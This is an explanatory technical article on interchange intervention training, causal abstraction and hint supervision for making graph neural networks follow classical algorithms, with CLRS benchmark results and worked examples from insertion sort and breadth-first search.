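# Interchange intervention training and causal regularisation for making neural networks follow known algorithms

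## Algorithms as causal models, and networks trained to run them

An algorithm is a fixed, step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an answer. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the network's answers match the right ones. Researchers often train networks on tasks for which a good algorithm is already known, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a graph (a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges). They can then ask whether the network's answers are right and whether it reaches them by the algorithm's steps.

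A network that returns the correct shortest path every time may not be following the intended algorithm. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) point out in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* that all sorting algorithms give the same output for the same list, and a small set of inputs and outputs may not be enough to identify which algorithm produced them. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of network to mark, step by step, which nodes of a graph a search has reached. On graphs of 50 nodes, one of them, a graph attention network, scored 100.0% on the final step but only 93.97% averaged over all steps, so its final answers were right but some of its intermediate states differed from the algorithm's.

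The difference matters to someone who wants to rely on the algorithm's known properties, such as working on graphs of any size. It also matters to researchers who build methods for interpreting networks, because they want to test those methods on networks whose inner workings they already know.

### Causal models and interventions

To say precisely that a network runs an algorithm, we need to describe both in the same form, usually as a structural causal model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines such a model as a set of variables, each with a set of possible values, a set of parents (other variables) and a structural equation that computes it from its parents. Variables without parents are the inputs, and variables that nothing else depends on are the outputs. A program can be written in this form by making each intermediate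 quantity a variable and the line of code that computes it the variable's equation. In a network, each neuron's activation is a variable, and its equation is the weighted sum and nonlinearity that produce it. The algorithm written in this form is the target causal model.

An intervention replaces a variable's structural equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged, so downstream variables are recomputed and upstream variables keep their values. The notation $M_{V \leftarrow v}$ denotes the model $M$ with the variable $V$ fixed at the value $v$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give an example with two variables, a digit $X$, which is 0 by default, and a truth value $Y$, which is true when $X$ exceeds 5. Setting $X$ to 7 makes $Y$ true, but setting $Y$ to true leaves $X$ at 0, and $Y$ no longer depends on $X$.

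Unlike a table of inputs and outputs, a causal model includes these what-if answers. Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* that any input–output behaviour fits a model with two variables, one for the input and one for the output. A claim that a network runs one algorithm rather than another therefore has to be about the variables in between.

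### Breadth-first search as a causal model

Breadth-first search finds every node that one can get to from a given start node, by spreading outward one edge at a time. The target causal model has a bit $x_i^{(t)}$ for each node $i$ and each step $t$, with 1 for "reached". Its inputs are the start node $s$ and the set of edges $E$. The rules, which follow the formulation of Veličković and colleagues, are

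$$x_i^{(1)} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i = s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad x_i^{(t)} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_i^{(t-1)} = 1\\ 1 & \text{if } x_j^{(t-1)} = 1 \text{ for some } j \text{ with } (j,i)\in E\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The search has reached a node at step $t$ if it had reached that node or one of its neighbours at step $t-1$. All nodes update at once. An intervention could set a distant node's bit to 1 at step 3. Under the model, the bits of that node's neighbours would then be 1 by step 4, wherever the start node was.

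Textbooks usually present a different version. The pseudocode in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives each node a colour flag, a distance, a predecessor and a place in a queue, and it processes one node at a time in queue order. Both versions reach the same nodes, but they have different intermediate variables and predict different effects from interventions. "Breadth-first search" can therefore refer to more than one causal model, and a researcher has to choose one for the claim that a network implements breadth-first search to have a definite meaning.

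### Alignment and interchange interventions

An alignment pairs each variable of the target causal model with a part of the network. For a network that processes a graph in rounds, one natural alignment pairs the bit $x_i^{(t)}$ with the list of numbers the network holds for node $i$ after round $t$. In the general theory of Geiger and colleagues, an alignment divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, and maps the settings of each group to the values of its variable. Any network variables left over form one further group, called the unaligned components.

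To compare the two models one would like to intervene on both in the same way. On the algorithm's side that is easy, because a bit is either 0 or 1. On the network's side it is not obvious which list of activations means "reached". Interchange interventions get round this by borrowing the value from another run. The model runs on a source input, someone records the value of the chosen part, and the model then runs on a base input with that part held at the recorded value. If $\mathrm{Get}(M, x, V)$ is the value that $V$ takes when $M$ runs on $x$, the result for base input $b$ and source input $s$ is

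$$\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V) = \mathrm{Get}\big(M_{V \leftarrow \mathrm{Get}(M, s, V)},\; b,\; \mathrm{Out}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Out}$ is the output.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers into an intermediate sum $S_1$ and then adds the third. Take (1, 3, 5) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. In the algorithm, $S_1$ is 4 on the base input and 9 on the source input, so replacing the base value of $S_1$ with the source value changes the output from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. If some hidden neuron plays the role of $S_1$, then replacing its activation on the base input with its activation on the source input should make the network output 14 as well. If the network outputs anything else, the hypothesis is wrong for that neuron.

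One match is a single piece of evidence. Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when the match never fails. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the algorithm, $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, $\Pi(V)$ for the part of the network that the alignment pairs with $V$, and $\kappa$ for the map from raw network outputs to answers (often just "take the highest-scoring class"). The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, with respect to $V$, if for every base input $b$ and source input $s$

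$$\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{A}, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

Geiger and colleagues state the condition for one intermediate variable at a time, substituting the equations for the algorithm's other intermediate variables into those that remain. The general theory also allows several swaps at once, each with its own source input. Changing the bits of two nodes together in a model like breadth-first search requires such simultaneous swaps.

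Real networks seldom satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers report how often it holds. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two outputs match:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|^2}\sum_{b,s \in \mathcal{X}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{A}, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so in practice researchers sample pairs at random. The measure is still in use, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded metric of faithfulness.

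### A network with perfect answers and imperfect interventions

Geiger and colleagues give an example, small enough to check by hand, in which the task is to compute the logical "and" of two inputs. The algorithm copies the first input into $V_1$ and the second into $V_2$, then returns true if both are true. The network has two hidden units, $h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and answers true when their sum exceeds 1. The alignment pairs $V_1$ with $h_1$ and $V_2$ with $h_2$.

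| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

All four answers are correct. But if we swap $V_1$, with (false, true) as the base input and (true, false) as the source input, the algorithm and the network disagree. In the algorithm, $V_1$ becomes true and $V_2$ is already true, so the output is true. In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.45 and $h_2$ stays at 0.50, so the sum is 0.95 and the answer is false. The weights make each hidden unit carry mostly its own input plus a small leak from the other one, and the sum passes the threshold on (true, true) only because both leaks are present. No ordinary input produces the pair (0.45, 0.50), so testing on inputs alone could not have exposed this dependence.

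Across both variables and all sixteen ordered pairs of inputs, six of the 32 swaps fail, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. A useless alignment, in which swaps never affect the network's output, would still score 75%, because 24 of the 32 swaps leave the algorithm's answer unchanged. Accuracy is hard to interpret without such a baseline, especially when the output can take only two values.

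Any such figure also depends on the choice of alignment and the choice of swaps. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which searched for causal mechanisms in the language model Alpaca, treats an algorithm as a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate, so researchers must choose the swaps. If the sampled pairs rarely differ in the variable under test, a network can easily score high.

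### What a probe can and cannot establish

An older and simpler way to look for an algorithm's variable inside a network is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the variable from the network's hidden state. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains information about the variable, but the network may not use it. Geiger and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of the method.

A probe can read a variable from a neuron that has no effect on the output. For example, we can add a neuron to the adding network that holds the sum of the first two inputs, and set all its outgoing weights to zero. A probe will read $S_1$ from it without error, but an interchange intervention on it will leave the output unchanged at 9, where the algorithm predicts 14. Probes can also mislead when the network does use the neuron, as the network for "and" uses $h_1$. A probe that tests whether $h_1$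 is above 0.25 recovers the first input perfectly on all four inputs, yet three of the sixteen swaps on that unit fail. Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence from Elazar and others, who removed information about a concept from a trained language model's hidden states and found that the success of a probe did not track whether the concept had a causal effect.

If a probe and a network are trained together, so that the network's weights also change to make a variable easier to read, the result is multi-task training, which Geiger and colleagues describe as a form of supervised probing. Training a network to predict an algorithm's intermediate values is an example. It lets a probe read those values from the network, but does not by itself ensure that the network uses them to compute its answer.

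### Neural algorithmic reasoners

A neural algorithmic reasoner is a network that researchers train to execute a classical algorithm. Most are graph neural networks, which hold a list of numbers for each node and apply the same layer over and over, once per step of the algorithm. The layer works by message passing. Each node $i$ collects a message from every neighbour $j$, combines the messages in a way that does not depend on their order, and updates its own state:

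$$h_i^{(t)} = U\Big(z_i^{(t)},\; \bigoplus_{(j,i)\in E} M\big(z_i^{(t)}, z_j^{(t)}, e_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

Here $z_i^{(t)}$ is the encoded state of node $i$, $e_{ij}$ holds the features of the edge, such as its length, $M$ and $U$ are learned functions, and $\bigoplus$ is a sum, an average or a maximum. With a maximum, one round of message passing can compute exactly one step of breadth-first search, in which a node's value becomes 1 if it or any of its neighbours had a 1.

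Veličković and colleagues used this message-passing layer as the processor in an encode-process-decode design. At each step, an encoder turns the algorithm's current values and the previous hidden state into $z_i^{(t)}$, from which the processor produces the new hidden state $h_i^{(t)}$. A decoder then outputs the algorithm's next values, some of which become inputs to the next step, and a separate small network predicts when to stop. The encoders and decoders were linear maps, so that the processor did most of the computation. Both the decoded values and the hidden state carry information from one step to the next, but the algorithm defines only the quantities in the decoded values.

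Veličković and colleagues trained networks on graphs of 20 nodes and tested them on graphs of 20, 50 and 100. On 20 nodes, the versions that took the average or the maximum of the messages both predicted reachability perfectly. On 100 nodes, the maximum version scored 99.80% at the last step and the average version scored 21.40%. The networks were learning a shortest-path algorithm at the same time, and they note that every graph network in the comparison could have learned the breadth-first rule by itself, so the drop does not show that averaging fails in general. It does show that two networks can score perfectly at the training size and have learned quite different rules.

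### The CLRS benchmark and its hints

Early work in this area used custom datasets, which made results hard to compare. The CLRS benchmark, named after the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, provides a common set of 30 classical algorithms, including sorting, searching, dynamic programming, string matching, geometry and a large group of graph algorithms. Veličković and colleagues selected them from 94 candidates in the book, leaving out, among others, problems too hard to solve exactly at large sizes and tasks whose answers are numbers.

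For each input the benchmark records the output and also a series of hints, the values of the algorithm's variables at each intermediate step. Every recorded quantity has three labels. Its stage is input, output or hint. Its location is the nodes, the edges or the graph as a whole. Its type is one of five:

- a scalar, meaning an ordinary number;
- a category out of several;
- a mask, a yes or no for each element;
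- a mask with exactly one yes;
- a pointer from an element to a node.

The type also fixes the kind of loss that suits the prediction. The reached bits of breadth-first search, for example, fit the mask type, with nodes as their location. (The benchmark's own word for a labelled record is "probe", which has nothing to do with the probes described above.)

Insertion sort, for example, moves one element at a time into its place, so the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 becomes 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and finally 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The benchmark's hints for each step are a pointer from every element to the one before it, a marker on the current position in the scan, and a marker on the slot where the element goes. The textbook version finds that slot by stepping backwards through the list. The hints skip those steps because a network can compare all positions at once, and the benchmark's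 designers tried throughout to make each hint predictable from the previous one with a single round of message passing. The hints therefore describe a particular, partly parallel version of each algorithm. Step supervision means training a network to predict these hints as well as the final answer.

The standard protocol trains on inputs of 16 nodes and tests on inputs of 64, which exposes solutions that depend on the size of the training graphs. In the 2022 baseline experiments, the message-passing network scored over 90% on nearly all tasks at 16 nodes. At 64 nodes, it averaged 51.02% over the 30 algorithms, and the best baseline averaged 52.31%. These scores are micro-F1, which counts both wrong and missing predictions.

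They cannot single out an algorithm, though. Depth-first search reaches the same nodes as breadth-first search on a graph of any size, so a network that ran one in place of the other would pass every test of reachability. One of the benchmark's own results is another reason for caution. The Deep Sets baseline scored 98.63% on breadth-first search at 64 nodes, against 99.89% for full message passing, even though it connects each node only to itself and its processor therefore cannot spread reachability from neighbour to neighbour. Much of that score must have come from the encoders and decoders, or from regularities in the random test graphs.

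There are several ways to train a network to follow an algorithm rather than only reproduce its answers. The network can learn to predict the hints. A penalty can discourage it from responding to input changes that don't affect the algorithm's next step. The architecture can restrict what the network carries from one step to the next to the algorithm's own state. Or training can apply interchange interventions and correct the network whenever its output differs from the target causal model's prediction. Which of these methods gives the best grounds for saying that a network implements the algorithm?

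## Training on the algorithm's intermediate steps

Step supervision relies on hints, which Veličković and colleagues call "fundamental" to progress on algorithmic reasoning. They present hints as a compromise between two older approaches. The first is to train a network on inputs and answers alone and hope that it finds the steps. The second is to train a separate network for each subroutine and connect them by hand. The second approach can work perfectly on larger inputs, but someone has to split every new task into subroutines first. Training with hints requires only one network, and researchers can reuse its weights on a task that has no hints.

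### Hint losses, feedback and teacher forcing

The network uses the encode-process-decode design described earlier, with one set of decoders for the hints and another for the final output. In simplified notation, the design that Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković (2023) describe in *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* is

$$h^{(t)} = P\big(h^{(t-1)},\; x,\; \hat{y}^{(t-1)}\big) \qquad \hat{y}^{(t)} = D_{\text{hint}}\big(h^{(t)}\big) \qquad \hat{o} = D_{\text{out}}\big(h^{(T)}\big)$$

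where $x$ is the input, $h^{(t)}$ is the hidden state after step $t$, $\hat{y}^{(t)}$ stands for the predicted hints, $\hat{o}$ is the predicted output and $T$ is the last step. $P$ stands for the encoders and the processor together. It has three arguments, so information can reach step $t$ from the past by three routes: the old hidden state, the original input and the predicted hints.

Training minimises the error on the answer plus the errors on all the hints. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, write this as

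$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \sum_{t} \mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}$$

For a hint that is an ordinary number, the loss is the squared error, and for the other types it is a cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives high probability to the true value. For a pointer, the decoder gives node $i$ a score $\alpha_{ik}$ for every node $k$ that it might point to. If the true target is $p(i)$, the loss for that node is

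$$-\log \frac{e^{\alpha_{i,p(i)}}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_{ik}}}$$

Some networks only predict the hints. Others, including the CLRS baselines, also feed their predictions back in, which is why $\hat{y}^{(t-1)}$ appears in the first equation. Early in training these predictions are mostly wrong, so each step starts from a wrong state. Teacher forcing avoids this by feeding in the true hints instead, but a network trained only on true hints gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes, and at test time it has only its own predictions to use. As a compromise, Veličković and colleagues fed in the true hints with probability 0.5 at each training step. At test time their networks used only their own predictions, although the number of steps still came from the true record.

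### The hints of insertion sort

The table below gives the pointers and the two markers (last two columns) that the network has to predict for the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1. The first element in the current order always points to itself.

| Current order | 5 points to | 2 points to | 4 points to | 3 points to | 1 points to | Just inserted | Now follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
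| 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

(In the first row the algorithm has not yet inserted anything, and both markers start on the 5.)

To get from the third row to the fourth, the network has to move the first marker to the 3, compare 3 with the sorted elements 2, 4 and 5, and place it just before the 4. Three pointers then change. The 4 now points to the 3, the 3 points to the 2, and the 1, which used to follow the 3, points to the 5. The hint loss penalises errors in any of these values at every step. The output loss depends only on the pointers for the final order, which are the same however the network computed them.

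### Do hints improve the answers?

In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) compared the published scores of three CLRS baselines with the scores of the same networks retrained without hints. The scores below are averages over the 30 algorithms.

| Network | 64 nodes, hints | 64 nodes, no hints | 16 nodes, hints | 16 nodes, no hints |
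|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 51.02 | 60.04 | 96.63 | 93.83 |
| Pointer graph network | 52.31 | 57.02 | 89.47 | 83.79 |
| Graph attention | 44.69 | 49.53 | 95.66 | 78.83 |

Without hints, all three networks did better on the large inputs and worse on inputs of the training size. The improvement on large inputs is harder to dismiss, because Mahdavi and colleagues did no tuning for the no-hint runs. The decline at the training size is weaker evidence, since Veličković and colleagues had selected their models using the 16-node scores.

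Results vary widely between tasks. For the message-passing network, the four sorting algorithms and Jarvis' march (a method for finding the outline of a set of points) account for about 7.5 of the 9 points gained. Without hints, heapsort rose from 10.94% to 63.72% and Jarvis' march from 34.86% to 95.46%, but binary search fell from 36.83% to 7.06%, and the search for bridges, edges whose removal splits a graph in two, fell from 72.69% to 30.36%. For the pointer graph network, the comparison is also not quite like for like, because that network passes messages only along edges that the inputs and hints specify. On tasks without a graph, removing the hints also removes all its connections.

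Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up, seemed likely to benefit from hints because its steps must happen in order. CLRS supplies ten hints for it, including each node's colour, its discovery and completion times, and pointers to the node being explored. Mahdavi and colleagues trained on subsets of these hints. Accuracy rose as they used fewer hints, and no subset beat using none. They also tried using the hints only to mark which hidden states should change, and tried rounding the hidden states to discrete codes, but neither did better than the network trained without hints. They list these attempts among ideas that failed and give no scores, so it is hard to say how large the effect was.

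Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, studied how much model design could achieve without hints. They noticed that switching hints off usually removes both the hint losses and the feedback loop, in which the network decodes something from its hidden state, encodes it again and uses it at the next step. That loop amounts to an extra round of computation. They kept the loop and dropped only the supervision, so the network could pass any content through it in place of the hints. They also removed the node numbering from tasks whose answers do not depend on it.

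This version, using a stronger network than the 2022 baselines, beat ordinary hint training on 14 of 18 tasks. Four of those 14 are the sorting tasks, for which Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report a single model. If sorting counts once, the result is 11 of 15. Sorting scores at 64 elements averaged 90.67% but varied a lot between runs.

For some tasks they then added a loss based on a simple fact about sorting: two lists whose elements stand in the same relative order, such as 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 and 90, 20, 70, 40, 10, take any comparison sort through the same steps. If $X$ is one such input, $X_a$ is its partner, and $f_t(X,i)$ is the hidden state of node $i$ after step $t$, the loss is

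$$L_t = -\sum_{X}\sum_{i}\sum_{X_a} \log \frac{\exp \phi\big(f_t(X,i),\, f_t(X_a,i)\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp \phi\big(f_t(X,i),\, f_t(X_a,j)\big)}$$

where $\phi$ is a learned measure of similarity. It is low when each node's state resembles that of the same node in the partner input more than that of any other node. With this term, sorting reached 98.74%, and the runs agreed much more closely. The loss favours no particular sorting algorithm.

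So hints are not necessary for good answers, but the evidence doesn't show that they generally do harm. In the same experiments, ordinary hint training scored 39.71% on depth-first search and the plain no-hint network scored 33.94%, the reverse of what Mahdavi and colleagues had seen with a weaker network. The way researchers use the hints also matters. Hint-ReLIC, the causal regularisation method described next, beat the no-hint network with unsupervised feedback on 14 of the 17 tasks with scores. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) notes that Hint-ReLIC gets 100% on depth-first search with additional hints whose pointers run in reverse. This suggests that some of the trouble with depth-first search came from the particular hints that CLRS provides.

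### CLRS scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores have risen well above the early baselines' average of about 50%. *GraphIR* (2026), which uses a language model to search for better architectures, reports an average of 75.98% for Triplet-GMPNN, the network that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova built on, and 89.21% for the best architecture it found, which has almost exactly as many weights. During the search, candid
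architectures were tested only on depth-first search. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) reports gains across many tasks from adding a loss that makes the encoder keep more information about the algorithm's current state.

The highest averages come from networks that keep a state for every pair of nodes. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports 97.04% for such a network trained without hints, and 97.20% when one network learns all thirty tasks together. The strongest earlier model, FloydNet, averages 96.64% with hints on ten of the tasks and 94.81% without them. The difference between the top two is small, and Mohsenvand's averages come from three training runs.

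FloydNet's two figures compare the same strong network with and without hints. Hints raise its average score by about 5.5 points over the ten tasks where it uses them. Nearly half of that gain comes from depth-first search, where it scores 100% with hints and 75.10% without. The strictest form of Mohsenvand's network, which carries only discrete bits from step to step, also gets depth-first search exactly right without hints, on graphs of up to 128 nodes.

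These percentages mostly count individual nodes, and a network can get most nodes right but very few whole graphs. Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, estimate that a network with 92% of nodes right would get only about 1% of 64-node graphs entirely right. (If errors were independent, the figure would be $0.92^{64}$, or about 0.5%.) When Mahdavi and colleagues tested networks on Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes, one network got 87.02% of nodes right but only 6.67% of whole graphs.

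The test graphs can also be too easy. In the CLRS test set, nearly all the bridges lie on chains that hang off the rest of the graph. Mahdavi and colleagues took a network that scored 98% on this task and tested it on 1,000 pairs of new graphs, each made of two dense clusters. One graph in each pair had a single edge between the clusters, which was a bridge, and the other had a second edge between them, so neither edge was a bridge. The network was right about both graphs in only seven pairs (0.7%), compared with 25% for guessing. It had learned to recognise the hanging chains and could not find bridges in general.

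A rise in CLRS scores need not mean that networks have become better at following the textbook algorithms. Mohsenvand's network, which has the best average score, is never given the algorithms' intermediate states, and nothing in its training favours these algorithms over any other way of reaching the answer.

### Recall and the way around the hints

The usual explanation for why extra information about the right steps can fail to help, or even hurt, starts from recall. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) used this name for joining the original input to the hidden state at every step. Recall was meant to prevent a network from losing information about the problem over a long run, since the network can always restore damaged information from the input. The CLRS baselines also have recall, which is the argument $x$ of $P$ in the equations above.

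Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, observe that training on hints makes networks follow the algorithm's steps more closely but has had less effect on the accuracy of the final output. They note that recall, which makes the input available at every step, contributes more to that accuracy than the hints do directly. With recall, the network can work out the answer from the input and treat the hints as a separate task.

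Sorting is particularly easy to do without following insertion sort's steps. In the sorted order, each element comes directly after the largest element smaller than itself. A network that connects every pair of elements can look for that element directly, which takes far fewer steps than insertion sort. Training on hints then makes the network learn both a quick way of sorting, because of the output loss, and a slow sequence of insertions, because of the hint losses. The two methods compete for the same weights, which may be why performance on the sorting tasks improved so much when Mahdavi and colleagues removed the hints.

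Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks on insertion sort with and without hints, and compared the pointers predicted after each step with the network's own final answer on lists of 64 elements. The network without hints settled nearly all its pointers in the first few steps. In the network with hints, the predictions changed more sequentially, but the intermediate pointers were only weakly related to the final output. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that the network may learn the hint sequence as a task unconnected with the answer.

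Mylonas and Spyropoulos found a stronger version of this in the official CLRS baseline. During training, the output loss fell quickly while the hint loss hardly moved, and the accuracy of the hint they tracked stayed low. They then applied the output decoder to the hidden states at every step, not only the last. By step 4 the decoder gave a fully sorted list for 32 of 64 test inputs, and by step 10 for 52. Insertion sort finished none of these lists before step 14.

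This is good evidence that the baseline did not follow insertion sort, but it is limited. Mylonas and Spyropoulos plot only 1,000 training updates, a tenth of the number in the standard protocol, so a longer run might have fitted the hints better. They also looked at only one algorithm, for which a shortcut is unusually easy to find. Recall may not be essential to the shortcut either. A network without recall could copy the input into its hidden state at the first step, though it would have to preserve the copy over many steps.

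### What hints can establish

Hints may still be useful for making a network follow a known algorithm. Most of the argument about them concerns test scores, and a better score without hints does not show that the network runs the intended algorithm. If anything, dropping the hints removes a reason to think it does, because training on answers alone cannot favour one sorting algorithm over another. When Mahdavi and colleagues dropped the hints, their 30 tasks shrank to 24 because several algorithms had become the same problem. For example, Dijkstra's algorithm and the Bellman–Ford algorithm both became "find the shortest paths".

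Similar ambiguities can appear within a training set. On a tree, which is a connected graph without loops, breadth-first and depth-first search give every node the same predecessor. A network trained only on trees could not learn from the answers which search to run. The hints differ, because the two searches visit the nodes in different orders.

Hints therefore let us reject some claims about a network's algorithm that we could not reject from its answers alone. Suppose someone claims that a network runs insertion sort, but its hint decoder gives the wrong pointers halfway through most lists. Either the claim is false or the network stores the pointers in a form the decoder cannot read, so the claim needs other support. The CLRS insertion-sort baseline fails this test even though its answers are good. Predicting all the hints correctly on lists much longer than those in training is a more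 demanding test than only sorting those lists. But Veličković and colleagues note that networks trained on hints usually do not reproduce them perfectly and depart from the target algorithm in subtle ways.

### What the hint losses leave open

Even if the trained network gets every hint and answer right, the hint losses guarantee only that a decoder can read each of the algorithm's variables from the hidden state on ordinary runs. They do not constrain what the network would do if someone changed one of those variables.

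A network can predict every hint correctly without using the hinted steps to compute its answer. For example, one half of a network could run insertion sort and feed the hint decoder, while a separate half sorts the input directly and feeds the output decoder. The hint and output losses would all be zero, but the first half, like the earlier neuron with zero outgoing weights, would have no effect on the answer.

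An interchange intervention can expose this. For example, the base input could be 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 and the source input 5, 3, 4, 2, 1. The intervention replaces the base input's pointers with those that insertion sort has reached on the source input just before the last insertion. These pointers link positions in the original list, not numbers, and they order the positions fourth, second, third, first, fifth. In the base input, those positions hold 3, 2, 4, 5 and 1. Insertion sort has only the 1 left to insert, so it moves it back past every larger element to the front. The result is 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, which is not sorted.

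A network that implements insertion sort has to make this mistake, because at this stage the algorithm treats the first four elements as sorted and never checks them again. The two-halved network would instead output 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is correctly sorted but is not what the algorithm would produce under the intervention. Step supervision does not penalise this output, because training never includes a run in which the pointers have the wrong value for the input and the target is what the algorithm would do next.

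Teacher forcing also overwrites a variable, but it does not supply such runs, because the value it writes is always the one the algorithm has on the same input. The correct next step is therefore the same as it would have been without the replacement. Teacher forcing does put some pressure on the network to use the hints when it has predicted one wrongly, because the corrected hint then disagrees with the hidden state and the network does better if it relies on the hint. This pressure fades as the predictions improve and such disagreements become rare.

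Hint feedback narrows the gap in a similar way. It lets the hints affect later steps, which they can't do in a network that only predicts them. But the network need not use the hints if the hidden state is also carried forward, because the hidden state is a long list of continuous numbers with room for the algorithm's variables and much else. Jürß and colleagues ran into this problem with depth-first search. They wanted their network to store its place in the search on a stack, as a recursive program does, so they removed the hints that made a stack unnecessary. The network could still learn to keep the same information in its hidden state, so they also stopped passing the hidden state from one step to the next, except through the stack.

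A network whose only memory is its hints could still bypass them. Insertion sort compares the original numbers at every step, so a network that runs it needs recall, which gives it the input throughout. At the last step, the network could therefore ignore the pointers it has received and sort the numbers from scratch.

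## Training for invariance to irrelevant input changes

An algorithm uses only a small part of its data at most steps, but a network trained on hints can use all of it. Hint-ReLIC, which Bevilacqua and colleagues introduced in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, trains the network to respond the same way when only the unused part changes. Their first example is bubble sort, which moves along a list comparing neighbours and swaps any pair in the wrong order. On the list [2, 1, 3], the first step compares 2 and 1 and swaps them. On [2, 1, 5, 3], the first step is the same because the 5 comes after the pair being compared. Putting the 5 between 2 and 1 instead, as in [2, 5, 1, 3], changes the first step, which now compares 2 and 5 and leaves them in place.

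Ordinary hint losses are computed on each run separately. A network could therefore predict the right first step on [2, 1, 3] and on [2, 1, 5, 3] for different reasons, one of which might depend on list length and fail on longer lists. Hint-ReLIC compares the two runs directly and penalises the network if it represents the same step differently. Most of the changes add elements to the input, which is meant to help rules learned on small inputs hold on large ones.

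### A causal graph for one step

Bevilacqua and colleagues describe an algorithm's run as a series of snapshots, where $X_1$ is the input and $X_t$ is the state of the data at step $t$. They split each snapshot into $X_t^s$, which decides what happens next and has to stay stable, and $X_t^c$, which can change without affecting the step. For the first step of bubble sort on [2, 1, 5, 3], $X_1^s$ is the pair 2, 1 and $X_1^c$ is the pair 5, 3. The split is different at every step. After the swap, the list is [1, 2, 5, 3] and the algorithm compares 2 and 5, so $X_2^s$ is the pair 2, 5.

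An index $I_t$ picks out one node or edge, and $Y_{t+1}$ is the next value of the hint there. In the causal graph, arrows run from both parts to the snapshot $X_t$, but only $X_t^s$ and the index have arrows to $Y_{t+1}$. Setting $X_t^c$ by hand therefore leaves the next hint alone:

$$p^{\mathrm{do}(X_t^c=x)}\big(Y_{t+1}\mid X_t^s\big) = p^{\mathrm{do}(X_t^c=x')}\big(Y_{t+1}\mid X_t^s\big) \quad\text{for all } x, x'$$

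Here $\mathrm{do}(X_t^c=x)$ denotes the intervention that fixes $X_t^c$ at $x$. The equation holds almost by definition for the algorithm. It is harder for the network to satisfy, because the network receives the whole snapshot and nothing marks which part is which.

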